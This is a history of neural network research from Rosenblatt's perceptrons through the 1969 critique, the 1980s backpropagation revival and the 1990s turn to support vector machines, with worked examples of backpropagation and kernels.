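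Later in the decade Rosenblatt ran experiments on whether memories could be transferred between rats and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars from changes in starlight, but he also kept building perceptrons. The last one filled a large room and was named Tobermory, after a talking cat in a story by Saki. It was supposed to see a mouse, hear it squeak and identify it aloud. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. It is not clear how he reacted to *Perceptrons*, and the only public reply from his side was Block's review.

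Rosenblatt persisted with neural networks, so not everyone drew the same conclusion from the failures of the 1960s. But he had no solution either. By 1969 he could not point to results from any other large American group, and he could not afford the machines he wanted.

### Money from the Navy and from ARPA

The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the perceptron from the start, was probably Rosenblatt's only important backer for that work. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. When ARPA opened its computing office in October 1962, the director had about $11 million for computing and behavioural sciences together, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online history. Rosenblatt asked for larger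 sums but did not get them from ARPA or the National Science Foundation.

Denicoff and his former colleague Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's support of the perceptron, gave different reasons. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and did not promise a large practical pay-off. He also believed that any line of research produces 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, after which the money does more good elsewhere. Yovits thought that the electronics of the time could not have supported a large perceptron, so building one would have been "pointless". He added that researchers had begun to lose interest in the field, and that the general attitude was that Rosenblatt's device worked in a simple way but had no future.

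Neither Denicoff nor Yovits gave Minsky and Papert's theorems as a reason. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. Yovits remarked on researchers losing interest. If funders took the departure of Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group as a sign that the field was finished, their refusals added no new evidence against neural networks, although outsiders would have seen them as a separate judgement.

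Practical usefulness does not explain ARPA's choice very well. The agency emphasised basic research from 1961 to 1966 and began to press for military results only towards the end of the decade. Symbolic AI also had little of practical use to show in those years, though it promised a great deal. According to Technology's Stories, an online publication on the history of technology, Newell and Simon's predictions about machines only a decade away helped to win ARPA's attention and then funding on an unprecedented scale. Critics have often blamed the decline of neural networks on Rosenblatt's exaggerations, but symbolic AI should have suffered too if exaggeration had been the deciding factor.

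Rosenblatt was also handicapped by his lack of a security clearance. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received one. The Navy worked with him anyway, and there is no direct evidence that the lack of a clearance kept him from getting a grant from ARPA.

Some accounts blame the Mansfield Amendment, a law of November 1969 that required defence research to have direct military relevance. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, Richard O'Brien, the head of biology at Cornell, called him a victim of the amendment and said that grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's unless it includes money for the rats and other projects. The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt in his last year and a half, but it came nearly four years too late to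 explain the end of Minos. The growth of federal science funding had also been slowing since about 1965.

### Minsky's campaign before the book

Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons for about a decade before the book *Perceptrons* appeared. He and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and people in computing remembered their conference quarrels of the late 1950s and early 1960s as "great spectator sport".

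Minsky had worked on neural networks himself. He built a learning machine on similar principles in 1951 and wrote his doctoral dissertation on neural nets, before moving to symbolic problem-solving in about 1955 (Berkeley, 1997, *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*). He had therefore tried the method he doubted, though he had not trained a perceptron. Rosen suspected that Minsky's doubts arose because he was upset to see a newcomer win fame in a field he had abandoned for lack of success.

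Anyone who followed neural network research in 1961 could have known the main technical objections. In a widely read survey of AI that year, Minsky wrote that perceptrons could probably never learn to recognise figures made of two separate parts, and that they performed poorly on shapes in new positions. Rosenblatt admitted much the same weaknesses in his book of the same year and called Minsky the "loyal opposition". In a review published in the same volume of the same engineering journal as Minsky's survey, J. K. Hawkins described the limits of single-layer networks as "extremely severe" and pointed out that nobody had found a general way of teaching the intermediate layers.

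Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky began the work that became *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but did not seem to be getting anywhere, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what the machines could do. Papert admitted to the same concern about money. According to a 1981 magazine profile of Minsky, they had set out to kill the perceptron, or at least to establish its limits, as a service to AI.

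Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* took years longer than planned because new problems kept appearing in the proofs, but its arguments circulated before it was published. The early researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticisms were having an effect by the mid-1960s, and Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Because the proofs came slowly, a researcher or funder who heard the criticism early may have been hearing an expert's opinion, with no theorem yet to check.

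Minsky gave conflicting accounts of the book's effect. In the 1981 profile he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". In his interview with Olazaran, he cited the Stanford Research Institute as a good example of a group that had already given up by the mid-1960s, when "the perceptron project was really dead". The dates of the Minos contracts support the second account.

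Berkeley doubts that there was much of a campaign. He argues that the hostility between the two camps was mostly a product of the 1980s, when connectionists needed a villain, and that Minsky went on proving results about neural networks. He relies partly on what Minsky told him in 1994. The testimony of Rosen and Yovits counts against him, as does Rosenblatt's 1961 preface, which already describes an extensive controversy over the value of perceptrons. Minsky did try to stop people from spending money on perceptrons, though he did not oppose every kind of neural network.

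Berkeley's stronger argument is that symbolic AI in the 1960s produced programs that seemed far more impressive than anything a neural network had done. STUDENT, by Minsky's student Daniel Bobrow, solved algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. Minsky's 1966 claim that it "understands English" was badly misleading, but the program did solve the problems. Minos was still making mistakes on map symbols it had been shown 75 times. A young researcher could have preferred symbolic AI on this evidence without hearing any criticism of perceptrons.

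### Olazaran's closure thesis

Olazaran explains the decline as the "closure" of a controversy, an idea he took from sociologists of science. He holds that evidence always permits more than one reading, so something else must end a dispute. In his account, one side gathers so many allies, such as funders, machines and respected colleagues, that the other can no longer answer effectively. The winners' view then comes to look like fact. The sociologist Harry Collins compared such knowledge to a ship in a bottle, because once the glue is dry, it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks.

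The thesis, applied to perceptrons, is that Minsky and Papert's results did not force anyone to give up on neural networks as a whole. People concluded that they should because symbolic AI had ARPA's money and the best computers, while two of the three groups that might have replied had gone. In a later article, Olazaran uses the term "official interpretation" for the belief that Minsky and Papert had shown progress was impossible, and attributes that belief to symbolic AI's rise and need for legitimacy.

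This is a convincing account of how people read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, since the book's theorems did not cover networks with several learned layers. Widrow thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it "couldn't do anything", and that their results had little bearing on the more complicated networks his group had studied. He said nothing in public because he had moved on to antennas.

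The thesis explains the departures much less well. Widrow left because he could not train a second layer and had found a better use for his learning rule. The Stanford Research Institute group had the same problem and then lost its contract. Olazaran records all this in detail and accepts that the machines had serious problems, yet he says that Rosenblatt failed to answer Minsky and Papert because he "was not powerful enough". This claim is hard to test. A working method for training multilayer networks would have been a strong answer, and Rosenblatt did not have one. If having such a method would also have counted as power, then saying that he lacked power adds nothing to saying that he lacked the method.

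The technical failures at three separate laboratories were weaker evidence than they might seem, however, because all three groups built their machines from units that were either fully on or fully off. In such a network, a small change to an early weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the output does not show whether the change was in the right direction. Backpropagation avoids this problem by using units whose output varies smoothly. The groups had good reason to think they could not train multilayer networks, but much less reason to think nobody ever would. Nilsson, who expected neural networks to be useful some day, seems to have understood this distinction.

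The term "closure" best describes what happened after the laboratories had left the field. In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" as part of the evidence for their view that intelligence requires a symbol system. The main American neural network projects had ended years earlier, some for technical reasons, but Rosenblatt had wanted to continue on a larger scale and could not get the money. The lack of a rival was therefore partly a result of earlier funding decisions, yet Newell and Simon treated it as evidence that those decisions had been right.

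## The 1970s and the return of the 1980s

In 1972 Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, intending to work on neural networks. Other students asked him why he bothered, saying that Minsky and Papert had proved the approach was nonsense. Minsky and Papert had proved limits on networks with one learned layer, and had only guessed that adding more layers would not help.

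### Edinburgh

Hinton described those years to Galanos (2024) in an interview about the history of AI at the university, then Britain's only well-funded AI centre. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks at about 40 and had worked on memory networks with David Willshaw. Longuet-Higgins gave up neural networks at about the time Hinton arrived. One reason was Terry Winograd's thesis at MIT. Winograd's program followed English instructions in a simulated world, such as to pick up a certain block and put it in a box, and no neural network could do anything similar.

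Longuet-Higgins had good grounds for an opinion. He had worked on networks himself, and Hinton says that Longuet-Higgins listened to his ideas, understood them and still thought them wrong. He also saw the results. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if his networks did not work within six months, then asking for another six. In about 1975, when Hinton helped him with a programming problem, Longuet-Higgins asked how Hinton could do that when he couldn't do anything else. His taste also influenced his view, since he liked neat mathematics and disliked probabilities. But he knew the work he was judging, while the students, as Hinton remembers them, were repeating a conclusion that was not in the book.

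The students also objected that neural networks could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself as one of its own steps. They thought recursion was the essence of intelligence. Hinton built a network that used it to draw capital letters. The network drew an I by first drawing a T and then adding a stroke across the bottom. The same units and weights had to draw both letters, so the network had to store its progress on the I while it drew the T. Hinton stored this information in connections that changed quickly and only for a short time.

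Hinton presented the network in 1973, in his first talk to the research group. People asked why anyone would do recursion in a neural network when an ordinary program could do it easily. That was a fair engineering question, but the original objection had been that networks could not do recursion at all. Hinton admits that he gave talks badly. He had also trained the network by specifying what every group of units should do at every moment, so it did not show that a network could learn such a procedure on its own.

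Nearly all of this account comes from Hinton, speaking half a century later. He names two people who took him seriously, Willshaw and a visiting philosopher, Aaron Sloman. He also thinks he kept his place as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to get rid of him.

After his doctorate, Hinton could not find a permanent post in Britain. He told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the country had "room for one ideology", which was symbolic AI. But symbolic researchers could not find posts either. James Lighthill's critical 1973 report on AI for the British research council had led to cuts, and Hinton's friend Mark Steedman, who worked on symbolic models of music, had to take a job in psychology. Olazaran points out that Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention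 as symbolic AI, and considers British work on such models relatively strong. Hinton's remark fits the AI group at Edinburgh better than Britain as a whole.

### Where the work continued

Researchers in several countries kept working on neural networks in the 1970s. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States built memories that could recall a whole pattern from part of it. Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg modelled how connections form between the eye and the brain. In the United States, Stephen Grossberg studied networks that learn without being told the right answers. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari worked on the theory of networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising images, based on the visual cortex.

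Few outsiders noticed the neural network research that continued through the 1970s. Yann LeCun, later one of the main developers of convolutional networks, was an engineering student in France in about 1980 when he read the transcript of a debate in which Papert, despite his earlier critique, praised the perceptron. LeCun went to the library to look for current work on such machines. He told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, that he found almost nothing recent except obscure Japanese publications, and he concluded that a separate research community in Japan had carried on after everyone in the West had stopped. His conclusion underrated the European work, which was hard to find.

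Hinton found a better reception at the University of California, San Diego, where he became a postdoctoral researcher with the psychologists Donald Norman and David Rumelhart. Rumelhart had previously followed the symbolic approach in his own research, and had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and Minsky's collection of papers on symbolic programs. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research, he became dissatisfied with symbolic theories of the mind in the mid-1970s. One problem was how to represent a person's knowledge of typical situations. Norman wanted models that could cope with errors, missing information and damage, as people can.

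Hinton met ridicule in Edinburgh and later interest in San Diego, though nobody had found a good way to train multilayer networks in between. Local opinion therefore affected what a researcher could comfortably work on, regardless of the evidence. But researchers in the two places also wanted different things from a network. A psychologist could value one as a model of human memory even if it did much less than Winograd's program, while AI researchers were likely to compare the two directly. The groups that kept working on networks had not solved the training problem either, so their persistence does not show that the sceptics had misread the evidence. Fukushima, for example, could not train all the layers of his network together to reduce its final error.

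David Marr was among the researchers who moved away from neural networks. He published network models of parts of the brain between 1969 and 1971, then decided that researchers should first work out what task the brain performs, independently of the neurons that perform it. Olazaran attributes this change to the outcome of the perceptron controversy, but Marr gave an explicit argument for it that others could challenge.

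When Hinton later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, Allen Newell thought neural networks were probably nonsense. But Newell was not certain, and he thought a large AI department ought to have one person working on them.

### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a network's error. Each unit produces an output of 1/(1 + e^−total), which rises gradually from near 0 to near 1 as its total input increases, instead of switching from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

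An example network has one input, two middle units, A and B, and one output unit. The input and the target output are both 1. The weights from the input to A and B start at 0. The output unit gives A a weight of 4 and B a weight of −2, and subtracts a fixed threshold of 1 from its total.

1. **Run the network forwards.** A and B each have a total of 0, so each produces 0.5. The output unit's total is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so it also produces 0.5, which is 0.5 too low.
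2. **Calculate the output unit's error signal.** This is the error multiplied by the unit's slope, which measures how quickly its output changes with its total. The slope equals the output times one minus the output, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The signal is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
3. **Pass the signal backwards.** For each middle unit, multiply the signal by the unit's weight at the output and by the unit's own slope. A gets 0.125 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.125, and B gets 0.125 × (−2) × 0.25 = −0.0625. A should become more active and B less active, because B pushes the output down.
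4. **Change the weights.** Each weight changes by the signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the value that came through the connection. The output unit's weights become 4.0625 and −1.9375, and the weights from the input become 0.125 for A and −0.0625 for B.

When the network runs again, its output is about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Training repeats these steps many times over many examples, usually with smaller changes.

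The calculation applies the chain rule from calculus. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, whereas testing a slight change to each weight would take a separate run for every weight. The all-or-nothing units of the 1960s have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so step 2 would leave nothing to pass back.

Backpropagation lacks the guarantee of Rosenblatt's learning rule. It can stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. Researchers found that it usually reached a good answer anyway. Hinton told Galanos that Minsky and Papert seem to have wanted a procedure certain to find the answer, and that nobody ever found one.

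### Several inventions

Different people arrived at backpropagation, or something close to it, at least five times. The table draws on Olazaran and on Liu's essay *Backstory of Backpropagation*.

| Inventor | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control theorists | 1950s and 1960s | They used similar calculations to find the best way to steer a system, without applying them to neural networks. |
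| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | He described the method in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish. |
| Paul Werbos | Early 1970s | He proposed it for neural networks but used it for forecasting in his 1974 thesis. |
| David Rumelhart, with Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1981 or 1982 | They published it in 1986, and it caught on. |
| Yann LeCun and David Parker, separately | Early to mid-1980s | Each published a version in 1985. LeCun's passed back desired outputs for the middle units instead of error signals. |

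Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, took his idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. He told Olazaran that he presented it as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons* and argued that real neurons respond gradually. By his account, Minsky replied that every neural modeller knew neurons were all-or-nothing, and called the work unpromising.

Minsky also remembered the meeting, and brought up Werbos unprompted. He said that the method was slow, typically needing 100,000 repetitions, that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, and that similar methods usually got stuck. These were real technical objections, and the one about speed was a good one, but Minsky was judging the method by his experience of similar ones. Neither man described any attempt to test it on a network.

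Werbos's thesis committee told him to consult someone reputable. He says he then wrote a clear 20-page paper on training multilayer networks, and that a Harvard scientist understood it and expected the method to work but did not consider it enough for a doctorate. Werbos suspected pressure from colleagues who disliked the whole subject, though he offered no direct evidence. The committee accepted the method once he applied it to a problem in political science.

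Hinton also undervalued backpropagation, even though he had helped develop it. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course, he gives Rumelhart most of the credit for the version they worked out with Williams. They got it working but did not publish it. Hinton moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1982 and concentrated on the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski. Its learning rule could also train middle units, and it used only information available at each connection, which seemed more plausible for a brain, but it was very slow.

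Hinton was so sure the Boltzmann machine was the better idea that he withdrew as a main author from a book featuring backpropagation, a decision he described to Mitchell as a mistake. He returned to backpropagation in about 1984, after setting it aside for about two years. He was a committed supporter of neural networks and had run the method himself, so early doubts about it did not have to come from prejudice or from copying others.

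### Hopfield's network

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began drawing new people into the field before backpropagation became known. In 1982 he published a memory network in which every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. Storing a pattern means setting positive weights between units that should be in the same state and negative weights between units that should differ. If a few units start in the wrong state, input from the others corrects them, and the network settles into the stored pattern.

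Hopfield used the mathematics of magnetic materials to show that the network must settle into a stable state. He defined a quantity, called energy, that never rises when a unit updates its state. The network therefore behaves like a ball rolling downhill, and the stored patterns are valleys where it can come to rest. It could store only about 15 patterns for every 100 units, and it sometimes settled in a valley that matched none of them.

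Willshaw had built a memory similar to Hopfield's more than ten years earlier, and two other researchers had circulated a report on energy in such networks in 1981, but neither had nearly as much effect. Trust in authority, which had earlier hurt neural networks, helped them in the 1980s. Anderson and a co-editor wrote that when Hopfield talks, "people listen", and one textbook author estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field by 1986. Hopfield told Olazaran that he could not separate the effects of his reputation and the mathematics, but that physicists would read a paper by him that they might have ignored from someone else.

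### What persuaded people in 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation in the journal *Nature* in 1986. Their main example was a network that learned about two families from statements that each named a person, a relationship such as "mother" and a second person. Given the first two terms, the network had to supply the third. There were 112 statements, and Hinton held back eight to test it.

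The network represented each person by six numbers. The researchers did not specify what the numbers should mean, but found that they stood for things like nationality, generation and branch of the family. This addressed an old problem in AI, that people had to design a program's representations by hand. It also showed psychologists how a network could turn facts about relationships into features and then use those features to work out new facts.

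Hinton lobbied for the paper's acceptance. He guessed that one of the referees would be the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and spent a long time explaining the work to him. Hinton believes that the family example, a result Sutherland could examine, persuaded Sutherland and got the paper accepted.

In 1986 Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that introduced most newcomers to the subject. The book presented neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI and claimed that backpropagation found a solution "in virtually every case" they had tried. Most of those cases were small. One network with four inputs learned parity only after training on each of the 16 possible inputs 2,825 times.

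Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg offered a more impressive demonstration with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. After training on 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds right, and on a further passage from the same speaker it got 78%. DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, still performed better. But NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research. DECtalk's developer later put the comparable part of that work at three years.

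In 1989 a neural network program won a backgammon tournament in London against seven other programs, five of them commercial. By the end of the decade, newcomers had some evidence that neural networks could handle more than toy problems, though few of the announced applications had become products.

### Conferences and defence money

Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* reports that 75 people attended a workshop on Hopfield's model at Caltech in 1982. The workshop was part of a series of meetings that grew into NIPS, which first met in Denver in November 1987 with about 600 people, or 750 according to a government study. Another conference, in San Diego that June, had drawn 1,500. When a speaker at a 1986 meeting in Utah mentioned Widrow's 1963 work, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

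Two researchers at MIT estimated that neural network research grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In their 1990 survey of 700 researchers in the field, about a third had come from electrical engineering and a fifth from physical science, compared with 18% from computer science. Much of the revival therefore came from outside the AI field that had dismissed neural networks. The MIT researchers called the recent arrivals "bandwagoners", and such fast growth was probably due partly to herding.

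DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987. Widrow directed it, and Hopfield and Grossberg were among the advisers, so it was hardly neutral. The study's report repeated the familiar story that DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem. Hinton had encountered the same belief in Edinburgh, and it was now part of the government's own history of the subject.

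The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with other methods on tasks such as speech recognition, a test that nobody had funded on that scale in the 1960s. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, explained that people believed large networks would do well on large problems, but that theory was not good enough to support this, so DARPA would look for experimental evidence.

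### The critics who remained

Minsky and Papert argued that the new networks of the 1980s would not work at realistic sizes. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different objection. They argued that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. A symbolic system explains this easily, because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. In a neural network, units only make one another more or less active, so the design allows a network to have one thought without being able to have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks might describe how the brain carries out symbolic processing, but could not replace it as a theory of the mind.

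Paul Smolensky, a member of the San Diego group, replied that a network could represent the parts of a thought as patterns of activity spread over many units, and that these patterns could vary slightly with context. This showed how a network might have both thoughts about Mary and Paul, but it did not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a mind that has one must have the other.

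Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, neural networks could still be a good way to build useful machines, since a network could learn to handle both sentences without its design requiring it to. They went further when they wrote that "nothing of any importance has happened" since the arguments of twenty or thirty years earlier. But by 1988 researchers had overcome the main technical obstacle of the 1960s, which was how to train multilayer networks.

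Tomaso Poggio, a leading computer vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every 20 years and made them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea. The idea had been perceptrons in the 1960s and was now connectionism. Poggio granted that neural networks raised interesting problems, but he said, correctly as of 1988, that they had not solved the big problems of vision or speech. He saw a good chance that they would fall out of favor, as perceptrons had, once the hype faded.

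## How machine learning turned to support vector machines

In the early 1990s, Larry Jackel's research group at Bell Labs in New Jersey produced both the best neural networks for reading handwriting and the method that displaced neural networks from most machine-learning research. Yann LeCun developed the group's convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image. His colleagues Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik invented the support vector machine.

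The inventors of the support vector machine had first-hand experience with neural networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing them with older methods related to the support vector machine in Paris in 1989. She dates the invention to 1991, when Boser decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms. The inventors worked at Bell Labs, down the corridor from the best neural networks in the world, whereas the students who told Hinton in the 1970s that neural networks were nonsense had been repeating a conclusion about a book.

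### Margins and kernels

A perceptron trained to separate the number 1 from the number 2 can put its boundary anywhere between them, and Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first such boundary it finds. A support vector machine puts the boundary at 1.5, because that point is as far as possible from both examples. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is called the margin. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, fix its position, so deleting all the others would not move it.

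With two inputs, a linear boundary is a straight line, which cannot separate the two classes in exclusive-or. Rosenblatt addressed this by putting association units in front of the learned weights. The support vector machine does something similar with a kernel, a formula that measures how alike two examples are.

Suppose each of the two inputs is +1 when on and −1 when off. One possible kernel measures the similarity of two examples by multiplying their matching inputs, adding the results, adding 1 and squaring the total. Comparing any of the four exclusive-or cases with itself gives (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, and comparing it with any other case gives 1. To classify a case, the machine adds its similarity to each "yes" training example and subtracts its similarity to each "no" example. In general, each similarity is also multiplied by a learned weight, but here the weights are equal. If only the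 first input is on, the total is 9 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the machine answers yes. If both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 9 − 1 = −8, so it answers no.

Squaring works because it has the same effect as adding features to the machine, including the product of the two inputs, which separates the cases by itself. The machine never has to calculate these features separately. A 28-by-28 digit image has 784 pixels and nearly 16 billion possible products of four pixels. A kernel that raises the total to the fourth power includes all of them, using 784 multiplications and a few more steps.

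The person who chooses a support vector machine's kernel also chooses its features, and training adjusts only how much each example counts. In this respect, the machine is a perceptron with an enormous, fixed layer of association units. It cannot build up features in stages as a multilayer network can.

### One optimum and a guarantee

In practice some examples fall on the wrong side of any sensible boundary, so training balances a wide margin against a penalty for each example that falls short of it, in proportion to the shortfall. This training problem is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible one. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, told Mitchell that people could at first solve it with standard optimisation software, and that computer scientists later wrote faster programs. Two laboratories using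 the same data and settings would get the same machine, whereas neural networks that started from different random weights usually ended up different.

The support vector machine also came with a theory of why it should do well on new examples. Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis had begun this work in the Soviet Union by studying the perceptron. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), their 1974 book contains a bound on the perceptron's errors. The bound builds on the convergence theorem's limit of R²/γ² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin.

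If a perceptron runs through its examples until it gets all of them right, any example that never caused a correction could have been left out of training without changing the result, and the finished perceptron would still classify it correctly. If each example is set aside in turn, and a perceptron is trained on the rest and tested on the one set aside, at most R²/γ² of these tests can fail, because only that many examples can have caused a correction. A new example is in the same position as one set aside, so the expected error rate is at most about R²/γ² divided by the number of examples. If R²/γ² is 100 and there are 10,000 examples, the expected error rate should be no more than about 1%.

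The number of features does not appear in this bound, so a machine with 16 billion features can still do well on new examples if the margin is wide. This is a good reason to look for the widest margin.

Vapnik presented a more general theory in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* at the NIPS conference in 1991. It limits the gap between a machine's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The limit depends on the machine's capacity, which is the largest number of examples it could fit however they were labeled. The theory was useful for choosing between machines, but its limits were usually far too loose to predict their error rates. For 60,000 examples and a capacity of 1,000, a standard version allows a gap of about 31 percentage points, at a time when good digit readers misread about 1% of images.

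Researchers in other fields recognised the method. In *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, the statistician Grace Wahba (2013) describes a 1996 conference session in Massachusetts where Vapnik presented the support vector machine and someone called out that it looked like Wahba's work. She saw that it solved a problem she had studied for years, but with a different penalty for errors. Her colleague Olvi Mangasarian had been approaching classification through mathematical optimisation, and neither had understood the other's work. Dietterich called the support vector machine probably the only case in machine learning where theory led and practice followed, though he mentioned a second case later in the same interview.

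### The trouble with networks

Anyone who wanted to try a neural network in the early 1990s had to write the code themselves. LeCun described the usual experience to the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Yann LeCun*. A researcher would program backpropagation in Fortran or C, choose bad starting weights, and make the network too small because textbooks warned against having too many weights. Lacking other data, they would train it on exclusive-or, find that it worked half the time, and give up.

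LeCun's group avoided these mistakes by writing its own software. He and Léon Bottou wrote an interpreter for the programming language Lisp so that they could assemble networks flexibly. Later, with Patrice Simard, they wrote a compiler that turned the results into products. LeCun said that nobody would put in so much effort without completely believing in the idea. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, would not have let them give the software away, so other researchers could not easily check what the group's networks could do.

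In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that neural network research had slowed because people thought good results required "arcane black magic". They thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because such networks were complicated to program. Bugs were also hard to spot, since a network with one often still learned reasonably well.

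These were good reasons for a working researcher to prefer support vector machines, and they had little to do with fashion. But someone who tried a neural network and failed could easily mistake a shortage of software for a defect in the method.

LeCun blames the emphasis on theory. He told Mitchell that neural networks were mocked even though they worked very well, because researchers favoured methods that were easier to analyse. He considers it "completely wrong methodologically" to dismiss something that works better because one's theory does not cover it. Mitchell remembered speakers in the same period taking care to say that they worked on "principled" Bayesian methods, which represent knowledge as probabilities.

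Vapnik had a different goal for machine learning. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a talk in which he compared studying learning to building a Stradivarius, and solving practical problems to playing the violin. A violinist can play beautifully without understanding the instrument. On this view, building a network that read cheques accurately did not settle the scientific question. LeCun's objection applies better to researchers who wanted machines that worked, and only where networks worked better.

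### The bets of 1995

On 14 March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets, with LeCun as witness. The stake in each was one fancy dinner.

| | Jackel and understanding | Vapnik and use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | By 14 March 2000 people will understand quantitatively why big neural networks trained on large databases do "not so bad". | By 14 March 2005 "no one in his right mind" will use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. |
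| Conditions | Understanding means clear conditions and bounds. If Vapnik is the one who finds them, he still wins. | None. |
| Outcome | Jackel lost. Nobody had such a theory in 2000. | Vapnik lost. People were still using such networks in 2005. |

Vapnik and Jackel both accepted that big networks worked reasonably well and that nobody could explain why. Vapnik expected users to abandon a method that had no theory, while Jackel expected researchers to find a theory. Researchers did not find one, but people kept using the networks. Simard, by then at Microsoft, was training convolutional networks with backpropagation in 2003.

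Vapnik's prediction was wrong, although he was in an excellent position to judge. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which he co-wrote with Guyon and others, directly compared methods on handwritten digits. He also accepted that networks could cope with new examples, even with very many inputs, since his lecture slides list them with support vector machines among the methods of the 1990s that could do so. He overestimated how much a missing theory would matter. His error cannot have come from copying others or from ignorance of the results.

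### LeCun's years away

LeCun, who had the best evidence for neural networks, stopped working on them in 1996. By then he and his colleagues had finished a system that could learn to read a whole written amount from examples, without being told where one character ended and the next began. They took another two years to write the paper describing it.

In 1996 AT&T split into separate companies. LeCun stayed with the part that kept the AT&T name, but the engineers who had turned his research into products went to Lucent and the cheque-reading business went to NCR, so his group lost its route to customers. AT&T also gave NCR its two patents on convolutional networks because NCR was selling machines that used them, although according to LeCun, nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was.

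LeCun told Mitchell that losing the project left him depressed for a while. AT&T promoted him to department head, and because the internet was growing quickly, he moved the department to work on DjVu, a format that made scanned documents small enough to send online. He returned to neural networks when he left AT&T in early 2002, hoping that NCR would not notice. When the patents expired in 2007, he celebrated with champagne.

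LeCun says that researchers' interest had already shifted when he had to choose a direction for his department, so opinion in the field played some part in his decision. But he had trained his networks successfully, banks were using them, and no experiment had gone badly. Widrow, by contrast, gave up layered networks in the 1960s because he could not train them, so his departure was some evidence against the method. An outsider who saw only that LeCun, a leading neural network researcher, had moved to image compression could easily have concluded, wrongly, that his networks had failed too.

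### "Neural networks" in the title

NIPS started as a meeting on neural networks. But in 2000, according to the opening of a 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues, the conference's organisers pointed out that having the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The terms "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" (a way of approximating probabilities) were positively correlated with acceptance.

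They cite no source for this and give no numbers. The computer science index dblp's *NIPS 2000* lists Todd Leen, Dietterich and Volker Tresp as editors of that year's proceedings, so "the organizers" probably included some of them. The remark was most likely spoken. A blog post, *NIPS 2010* (2010), repeats a similar list of words from the conference ten years later, given as joking advice on getting a paper accepted. "Elephant", "snowboards" and "paranormal" were associated with acceptance, and "Carnegie" and "Mellon" with rejection.

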